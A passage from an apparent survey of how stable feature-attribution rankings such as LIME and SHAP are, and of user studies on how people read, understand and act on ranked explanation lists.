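Chen and colleagues proposed a measure called ranking thickness, which records how reliably one feature stays ahead of another when the input changes slightly. Let $h(x,i,j)$ be the attribution of feature $i$ minus that of feature $j$ for input $x$. The evaluator draws a nearby input $x'$, moves in a straight line from $x$ to $x'$, and records the share of the line on which $i$ is at least level with $j$. Thickness is the average over many nearby inputs:

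$$\tilde\Theta(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\big[h(x(t),i,j) \ge 0\big]\,dt\right], \qquad x(t) = (1-t)x + t x'.$$

If the gap falls steadily from 0.3 to −0.1, feature $i$ is ahead for three quarters of the line, so that line contributes 0.75. A thickness of 1 means the two features never swap.

For the top $k$, the measure averages over pairs with one feature inside the top $k$ and one outside. In the credit example with $k = 3$, these are 15 of the 28 pairs. Swapping missed payments with debt ratio or reordering the last five features doesn't change the score. Chen and colleagues thus built into the measure the assumption that users read the top features.

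A yes/no count is hard to use in training, so they replace it with the average gap between features. An explanation can then count as stable even when two of its features are close enough to swap places. Across the 15 pairs in the credit example, the average gap is 21 points, but third and fourth place are only 4 points apart. Adding 40 points to missed payments would raise the average by 13 points without widening that 4-point gap.

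Chen and colleagues' training method, R2ET, rewards a model for large gaps between top and lower features and penalizes it when its derivatives change quickly. They tested it by searching for small input changes that kept the prediction but pushed features out of the top $k$. The table shows the percentage of the top $k$ features that stayed there. The last column gives the best result from any method they tried, including variants of R2ET.

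| Dataset | $k$ | Ordinary training | R2ET | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 8 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 97.5 |
| Bank | 8 | 83.0 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| COMPAS | 8 | 84.2 | 92.0 | 99.5 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50 | 59.0 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50 | 66.5 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| ADHD (brain networks) | 50 | 45.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| BP (brain networks) | 50 | 69.4 | 71.5 | 75.0 |

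R2ET or one of its variants came first on five of the seven datasets. On the bank data, standard R2ET did worse than ordinary training, while a variant without the penalty on changing derivatives kept every top feature in place. On COMPAS, a much simpler method came first. It replaces the network's sharp-cornered activation function with a smooth one. Chen and colleagues found that the most stable model consistently had the highest thickness, and they say R2ET sometimes lost because it optimizes only an approximation of thickness.

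The way researchers search for input changes also affects how stable a model looks. On the ADHD data, a search that maximized ordinary distance left 81 per cent of the top 50 features in place for the ordinary model, compared with 45.5 per cent for the search aimed at the ranking.

R2ET stabilizes explanations by training a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use. Their practical option is to reduce the explainer's random error.

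### Sampling until the top is clear

More samples make attributions more precise, but halving the error takes four times as many. Several methods save effort by sampling only until the top $k$ features are clear. They work roughly as follows:

1. Estimate each attribution from a modest number of samples, along with its likely error.
2. Sort the features and compare the gap around place $k$ with the error.
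3. If the gap is clear, stop. If not, take more samples, preferably for the features near the boundary, and check again.

In *SHAP@k*, Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023) developed such a method for lenders that must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. It calculates a range of plausible SHAP values for each feature and stops when the highest plausible value outside the top $k$ exceeds the lowest inside it by no more than a small tolerance, $\epsilon$. With a chosen probability, every feature it returns then has a SHAP value no more than $\epsilon$ below the true $k$th-highest value.

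Suppose a lender needs four reasons and the first estimates in the credit example are accurate to within 3 points. Years employed ranks fourth and could be worth 5 to 11 points, while loan size ranks fifth and could be worth 3 to 9. These ranges overlap, so the method takes more samples for the two features. Once both estimates are accurate to within 1 point, the ranges are 7 to 9 and 5 to 7, and the method can stop. It never needs a more precise value for missed payments, which was clearly in the top four from the start.

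Kariyappa and colleagues tested this on rejected applicants in four credit datasets, with $k = 4$. The new method needed 1.2 to 14.2 times fewer model runs than the usual approach, which keeps sampling until every feature's range is narrow. The largest saving was on a version of German Credit with 61 features, where the average fell from about 398,000 runs to 28,000. The smallest was on a dataset with 11 features, which has fewer low-ranked features to save runs on.

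The method doesn't guarantee the order within the top four, but a rejection notice may not need that order. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure for $k = 1$, 2, 3 and 4 when the order matters.

### Testing the order

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) provides tests for both the set of top features and their order. The order test first checks whether the top-ranked feature is really more important than all the others. If so, it checks whether the second is more important than all those below it, and so on until a check fails. The result is the number of top places that the evaluator can trust. The tests also correct for the fact that a feature may rank first partly because its random error happened to be positive.

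They applied the order test to SHAP values for neural networks on five datasets. On German Credit, with a 5 per cent error rate, they couldn't verify which feature ranked first for more than a quarter of the applicants. With a 20 per cent error rate, the median number of verified places was two, and no applicant had more than six. A measure that gives most of its weight to first place would often reward or penalise an explanation for a feature whose lead was within the sampling error.

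An evaluator who finds that a test fails can take more samples and try again, but repeated testing raises the chance that a wrong ranking eventually passes. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. One uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the evaluator checks. The other discards the samples for the two features it couldn't separate and draws a larger new set for both. It estimates the number of samples needed for each feature as

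$$n' = \left(\frac{z}{\text{gap}}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2),$$

where $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of single samples and $z$ is 1.96 for a 5 per cent error rate. If a single sample in the credit example had a standard deviation of 30 points, separating missed payments from debt ratio would take about 31 samples for each feature. Income and years employed would need 432 each, and recent enquiries and postcode almost 7,000.

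In repeated runs, the error rates of both methods stayed within the chosen limit whenever they reached an answer. The stricter test verified the set of top five features in every setting, but in nine of ten settings it failed to verify their order on at least some inputs. Claims about exact ranks therefore need much more evidence than claims about which features belong at the top.

These guarantees cover only sampling error. LIME and SHAP could both meet them yet rank different features first, and a small change to the input could still produce a different list of top features.

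### Repeating the whole explanation

A simpler check is to run the explainer many times and count how often the same top features come back. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, turn this count into a score. They choose a reference set of $m$ features, often from the average of all the runs, and find the share $q$ of runs that return exactly that set. The weight of evidence is

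$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{2^{-m}}{1-2^{-m}}.$$

The second term is the log odds that the set is right before any runs, assuming each feature is equally likely to be relevant or irrelevant. A three-feature set that comes back in 40 of 50 runs scores 3.3, and one that comes back in all 50 scores infinity.

The researchers ran each explainer repeatedly on 50 cases from each of four datasets, and for each run took the smallest set of features that accounted for 80 per cent of the total attribution. SHAP returned the same set every time for all 50 cases on two datasets, and for 25 and 41 cases on the others. LIME did so for 0 to 11 cases per dataset. Giving LIME more samples per run made its sets more consistent.

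Conti and colleagues take the generally positive scores as a sign that both explainers are internally consistent, but an explainer can score above zero without being very consistent. A three-feature set has a positive score if the explainer returns it in just over one eighth of the runs. A ten-feature set returned only once in 50 runs scores 3.0, nearly as much as the three-feature set returned 40 times. The share of matching runs is easier to interpret than the score.

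Their test on passengers of the *Titanic* shows that a stable explainer can disagree with another one. The reference set was sex and ticket class, which historical studies identify as the main influences on survival. LIME returned this pair in more than a quarter of its runs for every passenger. For 27 of the 50 passengers, SHAP never returned the pair and its answer didn't vary between runs, so running it again would not have revealed the disagreement.

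Averaging also makes a ranking steadier. *Spectral Model Explainer* (Ribeiro, Melquiades and colleagues, 2026) repeats its procedure with four random seeds by default and averages the scores. This reduces noise throughout the list but doesn't by itself show which ranks are now reliable.

### The rest of the list

Methods that sample until the top is clear deliberately leave the lower ranks noisy. In one example from Goldwasser and Hooker, the leading feature was so far ahead that it needed only the initial 100 samples. Most of the extra sampling went to features with high but uncertain ranks, and the method avoided estimating lower features precisely. In the four-reasons example, sampling stops while the estimates for recent enquiries and postcode are still accurate only to within 3 points, though the two are one point apart.

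A lender that needs only four reasons loses nothing if the order of the remaining features is unsettled. But if an evaluator calculates Kendall's correlation on all eight features from the same output, part of the score will be noise. A reviewer who wants to know whether postcode ranks fifth or eighth would have to ask for more samples for the lower-ranked features, whose order takes the most samples to settle because their attributions are close together.

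## What users say they read and where they look

Noise at the bottom of a feature list does little harm if users don't read that far. Researchers have asked people what they read, timed them and tracked their eyes, but nearly all of this work measures attention to an explanation as a whole. No published study appears to have measured gaze or recall for each line of a feature list, which would test the attention assumption directly.

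### What people report

The best direct support for the assumption comes from interviews by Krishna and colleagues. They spoke for half an hour each with 25 data scientists who worked at American technology and finance companies and used tools such as LIME and SHAP daily. The researchers asked what counts as a disagreement between two explanations of the same prediction, and the answers also describe what the data scientists look at in an explanation.

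| What they said they pay attention to | Share of the 25 |
|---|---|
| Which features are at the top | 84% |
| Whether each top feature helps or hurts | 76% |
| The order of the top features | 72% |
| The relative order of particular features they care about | 64% |

Of the 25 data scientists, 84 per cent called the set of top features "the most critical piece of information" they rely on and said they typically look at the top 5 to 10. Because the sample is so small, the true share among similar data scientists could be from about 65 to 94 per cent.

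Some metrics assume that users read far fewer than 5 to 10 features. Moffat and Zobel's reader would need a persistence of 0.8 to 0.9, rather than 0.5, to read that many on average. In the credit example, a user who reads only the first five lines of explainer B's list misses debt ratio, while one willing to read ten sees all eight features. The answer of 5 to 10 may partly reflect the software's default limit of ten features.

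The last row of the table doesn't fit the attention assumption. A data scientist who wants to know whether income outranks postcode will look for those two names wherever they rank. A rank-based discount doesn't account for this kind of reading, which 16 of the 25 described. Users who called the top features critical may also still read the rest.

Accounts from other users are similarly mixed. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular healthcare professionals, one clinician read from the top, checking SHAP's leading feature, a blood marker called NT-proBNP, against what they would have guessed. Another said that the colours and bars gave "a fast, well-rounded picture", which sounds more like taking in the whole chart at once.

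In *Visual Representation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, a doctoral dissertation on loan explanations, Meza Martínez (2023) showed online participants LIME and SHAP charts with the five most influential features. Several participants wanted to see every feature that influenced the decision, though people who ask for a longer list may still not read it.

### When ratings and gaze disagree

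All of this evidence is self-reported, and there is some reason to distrust it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors' ratings of explanations with where the doctors had looked. Nineteen intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a hospital simulation suite. They assessed a mannequin simulating a patient with sepsis, chose doses of two drugs, saw an AI recommendation on a screen and could then change their doses. Some recommendations were deliberately dangerous. The screen also showed four explanations, including a feature-importance chart.

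Doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. They also averaged more fixations on the explanations, 94 compared with 75, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real. Each scenario had the same explanations whether the advice was safe or not, so the doctors would have found no extra warning in them.

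The doctors' usefulness ratings did not correlate with their gaze for any of the four explanations. The panel of similar training examples got the most attention for its size, 6.1 times what chance would predict, but the doctors rated its usefulness at only 1.4 out of 4. The feature-importance chart got the least, at 3.3 times chance. Nagendran and colleagues point out that the training examples contained more text and probably took longer to read, so gaze partly measures effort. This would also be a problem for a line-by-line study, because users could look longer at a long or unfamiliar feature name without it being more useful.

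This study is evidence against taking ratings at face value, but it measured gaze on each panel, not on the features within it, so a doctor who looked only briefly at the feature-importance chart could have read the first line or the last.

### How long people spend on an explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had planned to study trust and assumed that participants would read the explanations. In their online experiment, people predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they saw a table of facts, made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Of the 283 people included in the analysis, 72 saw no explanation, while the rest saw the importance of each feature as coloured highlights in the table, as a bar chart or as text.

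In a second round of the experiment, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed the instruction. In 44.8 per cent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

People probably read more than the 87 per cent figure suggests. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. They had also put it in the easiest task, where every participant's first choice matched the AI's. Participants spent only about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

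The format of the explanation also affected how long people took. They took 1.9 times as long with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with text. The researchers attribute much of this to length, since a paragraph takes longer to read than a chart.

The total time people spend on a list is weak evidence of which lines they read. The list in the credit example has eight feature names, totaling 14 words, and eight numbers. At an ordinary reading speed of four words or numbers a second, the whole list takes five or six seconds to read. A person who spent five seconds on it could have read nearly all of it once, or the first three lines two or three times.

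People who ignore an explanation completely don't affect the choice of discount either, because a discount describes how attention falls from one line to the next among people who do look. If half of all loan officers never look at the list, every line loses half its readers, so both sums in nDCG halve and the score stays the same.

The effect of agreement is more relevant, because if people who already agree with the AI also stop higher up the list, no single discount suits every prediction. An evaluator might use a steep discount for predictions that confirm the reader's view and a gentler one for predictions that surprise them. Searchers behaved somewhat similarly, looking at more results because the first ones were poor. But Spillner and colleagues measured time rather than how far down the list people read, so it is still a guess that agreement has this effect with explanations.

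Several eye-tracking studies have the same limitation, because they measure gaze on the explanation as a whole:

- *When recommendations are explainable* (2026) compared explanations of a single recommendation, of the recommender system in general, and of both together, with 277 participants including a group that saw none. Combined explanations improved understanding compared with none, and greater visual attention accounted for part of the improvement. A combined explanation also contains more to look at.
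- *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) divided the time people looked at a tutoring system's explanation pages by the number of hints they had received. Personalizing the pages increased this figure.
- Haslgrübler (2025), in *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?*, studied the production of textile fibres. People who saw saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image, trusted the model more and looked less at the image itself than people who did not see them.

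The textile result suggests that a poor ranking could do more harm. A loan officer with no explanation might notice the applicant's heavy debts in the application form, but an officer who trusts explainer B's list might see debt ratio near the bottom and not go back to the form.

### Gaze within a chart

The laboratory study in Meza Martínez's dissertation, also published as the journal article *Does this Explanation Help?* (Meza Martinez, Nadj and colleagues, 2023), comes closest to a line-by-line measurement. Nineteen people, 18 of them university students, looked at approved and rejected loan applications with four kinds of explanation. LIME and SHAP each appeared as a chart of six features. Anchors gave a short set of rules that were enough to produce the decision. DiCE gave three counterfactuals, sets of changes to the application that would reverse the decision. A table on the left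 always showed the application's details.

Meza Martínez divided the features in LIME and SHAP charts into a top and a bottom group and measured the share of gaze time on each. The share on the top group was 7.9 percentage points higher for LIME than for SHAP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 15.7 points. This comparison between charts did not test whether the top group got more attention than the bottom one. The charts also showed only the strongest features, so the result does not cover a feature in 15th place.

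Still, 8 points is large compared with the differences between discounts. The next table shows the share of attention that each discount would assign to the first three features in a list of six.

| Discount | Share on the first three of six |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Geometric, $p = 0.95$ | 54% |
| $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$ | 64% |
| Geometric, $p = 0.75$ | 70% |
| One over rank | 75% |
| Geometric, $p = 0.5$ | 89% |

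If each of Meza Martínez's groups had three features, changing the chart shifted gaze by more than the 6-point difference between the logarithmic discount and a persistence of 0.75. An evaluator who uses one discount for both LIME and SHAP would then be ignoring an effect at least as large as the difference between those two discounts. The chart may have affected gaze because SHAP's shows the features adding up to a probability, so a reader has to follow all of them to see where the total comes from. In interviews after the experiment, participants praised SHAP's stacked features for giving a "great overview".

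The DiCE data cover every position in the display, though the positions are columns of changes, not features. The third counterfactual's share of gaze time was 9.4 percentage points lower than the first's and 10.4 points lower than the second's. Since the three shares add up to 100 per cent, they were about 36, 37 and 27 per cent. The logarithmic discount would give 47, 30 and 23. The first two columns got almost equal attention, much as the first two search results did in the study by Joachims and colleagues.

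These columns had no bars, so bar length can't explain the drop. But the third column was the farthest from the table on the left, which participants kept checking for the current values. Some may have skipped that column because of the distance or because two examples were enough. Meza Martínez suggests showing only two examples.

### Position and bar length

A sorted LIME chart orders its bars from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom, so even if a better study found that people look less at each successive line, it wouldn't prove that they favour the top. In the credit example, the linear correlation between position and bar length is −0.88. People might look at missed payments because it comes first, because its bar is the longest, or both.

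The two explanations imply different weights. If attention depends on place in the list, the eighth feature always gets the same weight relative to the first, which is 0.32 under the logarithmic discount. If attention is proportional to bar length, the weight depends on the applicant. Missed payments take off 40 points and postcode, in eighth place, takes off 2, so postcode would get a weight of only 0.05. If another applicant lost 14 points for the first feature, 13 for each of the next two and 12 for each of the other five, the eighth feature would get a weight of 0.86. So if attention does follow bar length, the logarithmic discount gives the eighth feature far too much weight for the first applicant and far too little for the second.

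The length of a bar also depends on how the software scales the chart. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of LIME and SHAP, noted that SHAP draws long bars even when every feature has a small contribution. Someone who doesn't check the scale may think all the features matter a lot. If bars attract attention, the effect therefore probably depends on their length relative to the other bars on the chart rather than on the number of points they represent.

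Studies of other displays suggest that both position and appearance affect what people notice. *Understanding Visual Saliency of Outlier Items in Product Search* (2025) reports an eye-tracking study of online shopping lists. People noticed products near the start of a list sooner and engaged with them more. They were also quicker to notice products that stood out, for example by price, and this held at various positions in the list. Products next to the unusual ones also got extra attention. The first bar in the credit example is both at the start and unusual, because it is 15 points longer than the next.

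*The Arrangement of Marks Impacts Afforded Messages* (2023) found that the order of bars in a chart also affects how obvious messages about ranking are to readers. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), medical experts who classified research papers preferred background colour to bar length, and found bar length more demanding. That study relied on what the experts reported, but it suggests that readers might distribute their attention differently when the same attributions appear as coloured words.

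Comparisons of existing explanation charts usually can't separate place from length. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), for example, compared several kinds of chart and gave each the same contributions in the same order. This was a sensible way to isolate the format, but the strongest feature kept its prominent place throughout. (In SHAP's force plot, one of the charts in that study, the strongest features are near the centre, so "top" there doesn't even mean the top of the page.)

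In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) tested explanations without bars. They gave 122 people recommendations for leisure activities, each with a six-sentence explanation, and changed only the order of the sentences. The sentences had no colour, bold type or other sign of importance. Median viewing time stayed between 38 and 42 seconds for all four ways of choosing the order, although the order affected how many questions people could answer afterwards. People can therefore take in different amounts in nearly the same total viewing time.

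Munduku and Negre chose the sentence orders to suit individual readers or groups of readers, so their result doesn't show that the first sentence has an advantage. They report accuracy for each ordering method, not for each sentence position. Their design could also provide accuracy by position, because each factual question concerns a detail that came earlier in the explanation for some participants than for others.

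### How to separate them

An experiment could vary the order of the credit model's eight features and, separately, whether bars are shown. Half the participants would see the largest contribution first and half the smallest. Within each half, some would see bars and others only the feature names. The table shows what would happen to debt ratio, which has the second-largest contribution.

| List | Place of debt ratio | If place attracts attention | If bar length attracts attention |
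|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first, with bars | 2nd | High | High |
| Smallest first, with bars | 7th | Low | High |
| Largest first, names only | 2nd | High | No advantage |
| Smallest first, names only | 7th | Low | No advantage |

Only the second row gives opposite predictions, so it is the most informative. Adding lists in random order would make place and length vary independently across all eight lines. The researchers could then fit a model such as

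$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,r + c\,\ell + u + v,$$

where $P$ is the probability that a person looks at a line, $r$ is its place and $\ell$ is the length of its bar relative to the longest. The terms $u$ and $v$ allow for some feature names being more interesting than others and some people reading more than others. A negative $b$ would mean that attention falls with place even when the bars are equally long. A positive $c$ would mean that longer bars attract attention wherever they are. If attention doesn't fall steadily, as with DiCE's columns, a separate term for each place would work better than a single slope.

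A third possible cause is that readers know how the list is ordered. Someone who knows that the largest contributions come first may choose to stop early, and someone who knows that they come last may start at the bottom. To test this, the researchers could tell half of each group how the list is ordered. If only the informed readers stopped early, the discount would reflect a deliberate choice rather than a habit of looking at the top.

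They would also need to vary the reader's task. *Task Matters When Scanning Data Visualizations* (2020) tracked people's eyes as they described either the trend or the outliers in scatterplots, and the task strongly affected where they looked. In half the trials, even people asked to describe the outliers missed at least one. A loan officer looking for the main reason and a reviewer looking for postcode could likewise read the same list differently, so a study that asked everyone to find the main reason would probably overestimate how much people favour the top in general.

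Meza Martínez had to space out the charts and cut them from seven features to six so that the eye tracker could tell which element a person was looking at. With 19 people, the difference between LIME and SHAP had a standard error of 3.7 points. A similar design would need about 260 people to reduce that to 1 point.

A memory test would be cheaper. Participants would see the list and, after it was hidden, name as many features as they could. But people often remember the last few items on a list well because they read them most recently, so recall alone could overstate how much attention participants paid to the bottom of the list.

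Researchers could also adapt Spillner and colleagues' hidden instruction to estimate the position discount without an eye tracker. They could make the instruction easier to notice, put it in a randomly chosen line for each participant, and compare how many people follow it at each position. If 60 per cent followed it in the first line and 20 per cent in the seventh, the seventh line would have a third of the first line's weight. Each participant could be tested only once, because anyone who found the instruction would probably read the next list more carefully.

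## Whether the top features shape what people understand and decide

People can look at a feature without learning anything from it, so researchers have to ask people questions or record their decisions to find out how much an error in a ranking misleads them. If the attention assumption is right, people should learn more about the top of a list than about the rest, and errors at the top should mislead them most.

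### What people learn from a chart

Collaris and colleagues tested three SHAP charts on 546 people in two online experiments. The charts explained a model that predicts Boston house prices from 12 features. The bar chart draws every contribution from a common zero line, and the waterfall plot stacks them. The force plot puts them in one horizontal strip, with features that raise the price on one side and features that lower it on the other.

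Each participant saw two of the three charts and answered nine questions about each. Two questions were about which features were in the top three, four were about whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and three were about the combined effect of several features. The table shows how often a typical participant would answer correctly, according to the statistical model fitted to the first experiment.

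| Chart | Top three features | Direction of effect | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

The top-three questions were much easier than the others. Bar charts did about as well as waterfall plots, even on questions about combined effects, which waterfall plots are supposed to make clear. Force plots did worse on the top-three questions, but mainly when they were the first chart a person saw.

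Part of the gap between question types comes from the questions themselves. Two of the direction questions asked what would happen to the price if a feature increased, which no one can work out from SHAP values alone, yet 91 per cent of participants expected a rise or a fall. One of the combined-effect questions asked for the smallest set of features that would lift the price above a given value, and 52 per cent would have been right if any sufficient set had counted.

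The top-three questions also made it clear to people what to look for, and in a sorted chart they only had to find the first three names. Their answers show that people can find the top features when asked, but don't show that they would ignore a lower-ranked feature, such as the seventh.

A correct answer also showed only that the person had read the chart correctly. Someone who saw explainer B's list would get full marks for naming missed payments, income and years employed, even though debt ratio matters more to the credit model than income or years employed.

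Neither experiment varied the order of the features as a separate factor. The second came closest by redrawing the waterfall plot so that people read down from the average prediction to the final one. This made no notable difference to their answers.

### Misjudging a feature in plain sight

People can also misjudge a feature they are looking at. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word shaded red. A darker shade meant the word had mattered more to a model judging the review's sentiment. Participants rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to the model. The shades were random, so the wording of the sentence gave no clue to the right answer.

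The shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, first with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real attributions from integrated gradients. The table shows which other factors had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

| Factor | English, random shades | German, random shades | English, real attributions |
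|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of sentences already seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's shade in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
| Place in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

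In the first experiment, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured box. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment also got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly rated what would have mattered to *them*.

The effect of rank is the most relevant to top-weighted measures. The same shade on a word got a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker. One participant rated a word 3 because its shade seemed to be the third darkest.

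Fading attention can't easily explain this, because the question pointed to the word. The word's position can't easily explain it either, because the shading was random and the darkest word could be anywhere in the sentence. A low rank can apparently make a feature seem less important even to someone who has looked at it. If the same happens with lists, explainer B's error could do harm in two ways. Some people wouldn't read as far as debt ratio, and those who did might think it mattered even less than its small score suggested.

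This would be a reason to care about rank regardless of where people look. It also means people may judge the same number of points differently for different applicants. In the credit example, income takes off 12 points, which looks modest below deductions of 40 and 25. If an applicant's other features each took off 5 points or fewer, the same 12 points would look like the main problem.

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the errors. Replacing the shading with bars removed the effect of word length, because every word then had the same space for its bar. They also tried predicting how people would misjudge each word and adjusting its shade to compensate. This stopped ratings from drifting as people saw more sentences, but introduced a different distortion related to word length. Neither method removed the effect of rank, although the researchers had expected bars with a fixed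 scale to do so.

### Three features or six

In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between two explanations for a targeted advertisement or a loan decision. In each pair, one explanation had three features and the other six. The explanations also differed in format and in how specific the features were, and the researchers used people's choices to separate the effects of these differences.

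In the first study, 216 people preferred explanations with six features for both advertisements and loan refusals. The estimates imply that an average respondent choosing between two explanations that differed only in length would pick the longer one about 66 per cent of the time for advertisements and 72 per cent for refusals. The second study, with 960 people, covered approved and refused loans for either a laptop or a house. Respondents again preferred six features, except for refused laptop loans, where the difference was not significant.

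In the credit example, the first three features account for 77 of the 100 points the applicant lost, and the first six account for 95. People who want the longer list may want those extra 18 points explained, or may just find a longer explanation more convincing. The studies can't distinguish these reasons, because they didn't test what respondents understood. They also asked respondents to imagine being a person in a story, so nobody was choosing an explanation of a decision about their own loan.

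Ramon and colleagues didn't vary the order of the features separately. Their result is evidence against cutting every list to three features, but it doesn't show how much weight the fourth, fifth and sixth should get.

### Changing the order

The clearest evidence that order affects understanding comes from Munduku and Negre's experiment. They reordered the six sentences explaining each leisure recommendation, which covered topics such as price, travel and availability.

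Participants had first written about four other situations, such as choosing a phone plan. Software estimated which kinds of information each person emphasized, and the researchers used these estimates to order the sentences in four ways. After reading each explanation, participants answered two questions about it from memory.

| How the sentences were ordered | Correct answers | Would accept the recommendation |
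|---|---|---|
| By the reader's own emphasis | 86.5% | 39.3% |
| By another participant's emphasis | 66.0% | 41.0% |
| By the other participants' average emphasis | 63.9% | 45.9% |
| By a language model given the reader's profile | 73.0% | 45.9% |

Order alone changed the share of correct answers by more than 20 percentage points. The differences in acceptance were small enough to be due to chance, so readers who understood an explanation better were not noticeably more likely to follow the recommendation. A study that measured only acceptance would have missed the effect on understanding.

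The result probably isn't due to people stopping before the end of the explanation. Six sentences of about 12 words take roughly 18 seconds to read at four words a second, and the median participant kept each explanation open for about 40 seconds, so most people had time to read everything twice. Perhaps they remembered more when the explanation began with what they cared about, or when related facts were next to each other.

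In the third row of the table, an order based on what people emphasize on average did no better than a stranger's order. This is awkward for rank-based metrics because a reference ranking also gives every reader the same order. Even if that order describes the model perfectly, it may not be the easiest one for a particular person to understand.

However, none of the four orders sorted the sentences by their importance to a model, so the experiment doesn't show how an attribution ranking would compare. A 20-point gain from rearranging six short sentences is also surprisingly large, and the experiment should be repeated with real feature lists before anyone relies on the result.

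### Letting people stop when they have enough

Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, ranked sentences of evidence so that people could check a claim after reading as few as possible. Their main metric compares the place where a reader first has enough evidence, $m$, with the earliest place that any order could achieve, $m^*$:

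$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m - m^* + 1}.$$

The score is 1 if the ranking is as efficient as possible, and one half if the reader has to read one extra sentence. It suits explanations better than a measure that stops at the first useful item, because it accounts for cases where several items are sufficient only in combination.

Suppose a loan officer needs enough features to account for at least 75 of the applicant's 100 lost points. The first three features account for 77 points in both the reference ranking and explainer A's list. In explainer B's list, the first six account for only 73, so the officer also needs the seventh, debt ratio, to pass 75. A therefore scores 1 and B scores 0.2.

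Five people with a computer-science background tested the approach on 100 claims. In one condition, they read a ranked list one sentence at a time and stopped when they were ready to decide. In the other, they saw a fixed set of sentences that a language model had selected.

| | Ranked list, free to stop | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong decisions | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
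| Sentences read on average | 2.48 | 3.85 |

The smallest sufficient set averaged 1.88 sentences, so readers of the ranked list stopped soon after they had read enough. This supports the idea that readers start at the top and stop early, and that they stop because they have settled the question. People using search engines also tended to stop for this reason.

The experiment changed how much evidence people could read as well as its order. People with the ranked list could keep reading if the first sentences weren't enough, an option people with the fixed set didn't have. Most of the difference in correct decisions came from undecided cases, so access to more evidence may have mattered more than its order. Also, someone checking a claim can often tell when it is settled, but a loan officer can't tell how much of the score is still unexplained unless the display gives a total.

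### Decisions about fraud

Understanding an explanation may not lead to better decisions. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts and real card transactions. They picked transactions that the fraud model was unsure about, half of them fraudulent, so guessing would be right half the time.

The analysts first worked with only the transaction data, then also saw the model's score, and finally saw the score with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six largest contributions in order of absolute size, with red for features that raised suspicion and green for those that lowered it.

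| Information shown | Decisions | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |

The analysts were most accurate with the data alone, though also slowest. Adding the score made them faster, but their accuracy fell to barely better than chance. They were more accurate with explanations than with the score alone, but that difference could have been luck.

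Some of the gain in speed may have come from practice, because the analysts always did the three stages in the same order. They also saw different transactions at each stage. Three people are too few to show how analysts in general would respond.

The study gives only weak evidence about the effect of the top features. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared an average of 53 per cent of their six features, so analysts often saw quite different lists. Accuracy was 3 percentage points higher with SHAP. If we treat the decisions as independent, the true difference could be anywhere from 11 points in SHAP's favour to 5 points in TreeInterpreter's, so the study could easily have missed an important effect of the top features.

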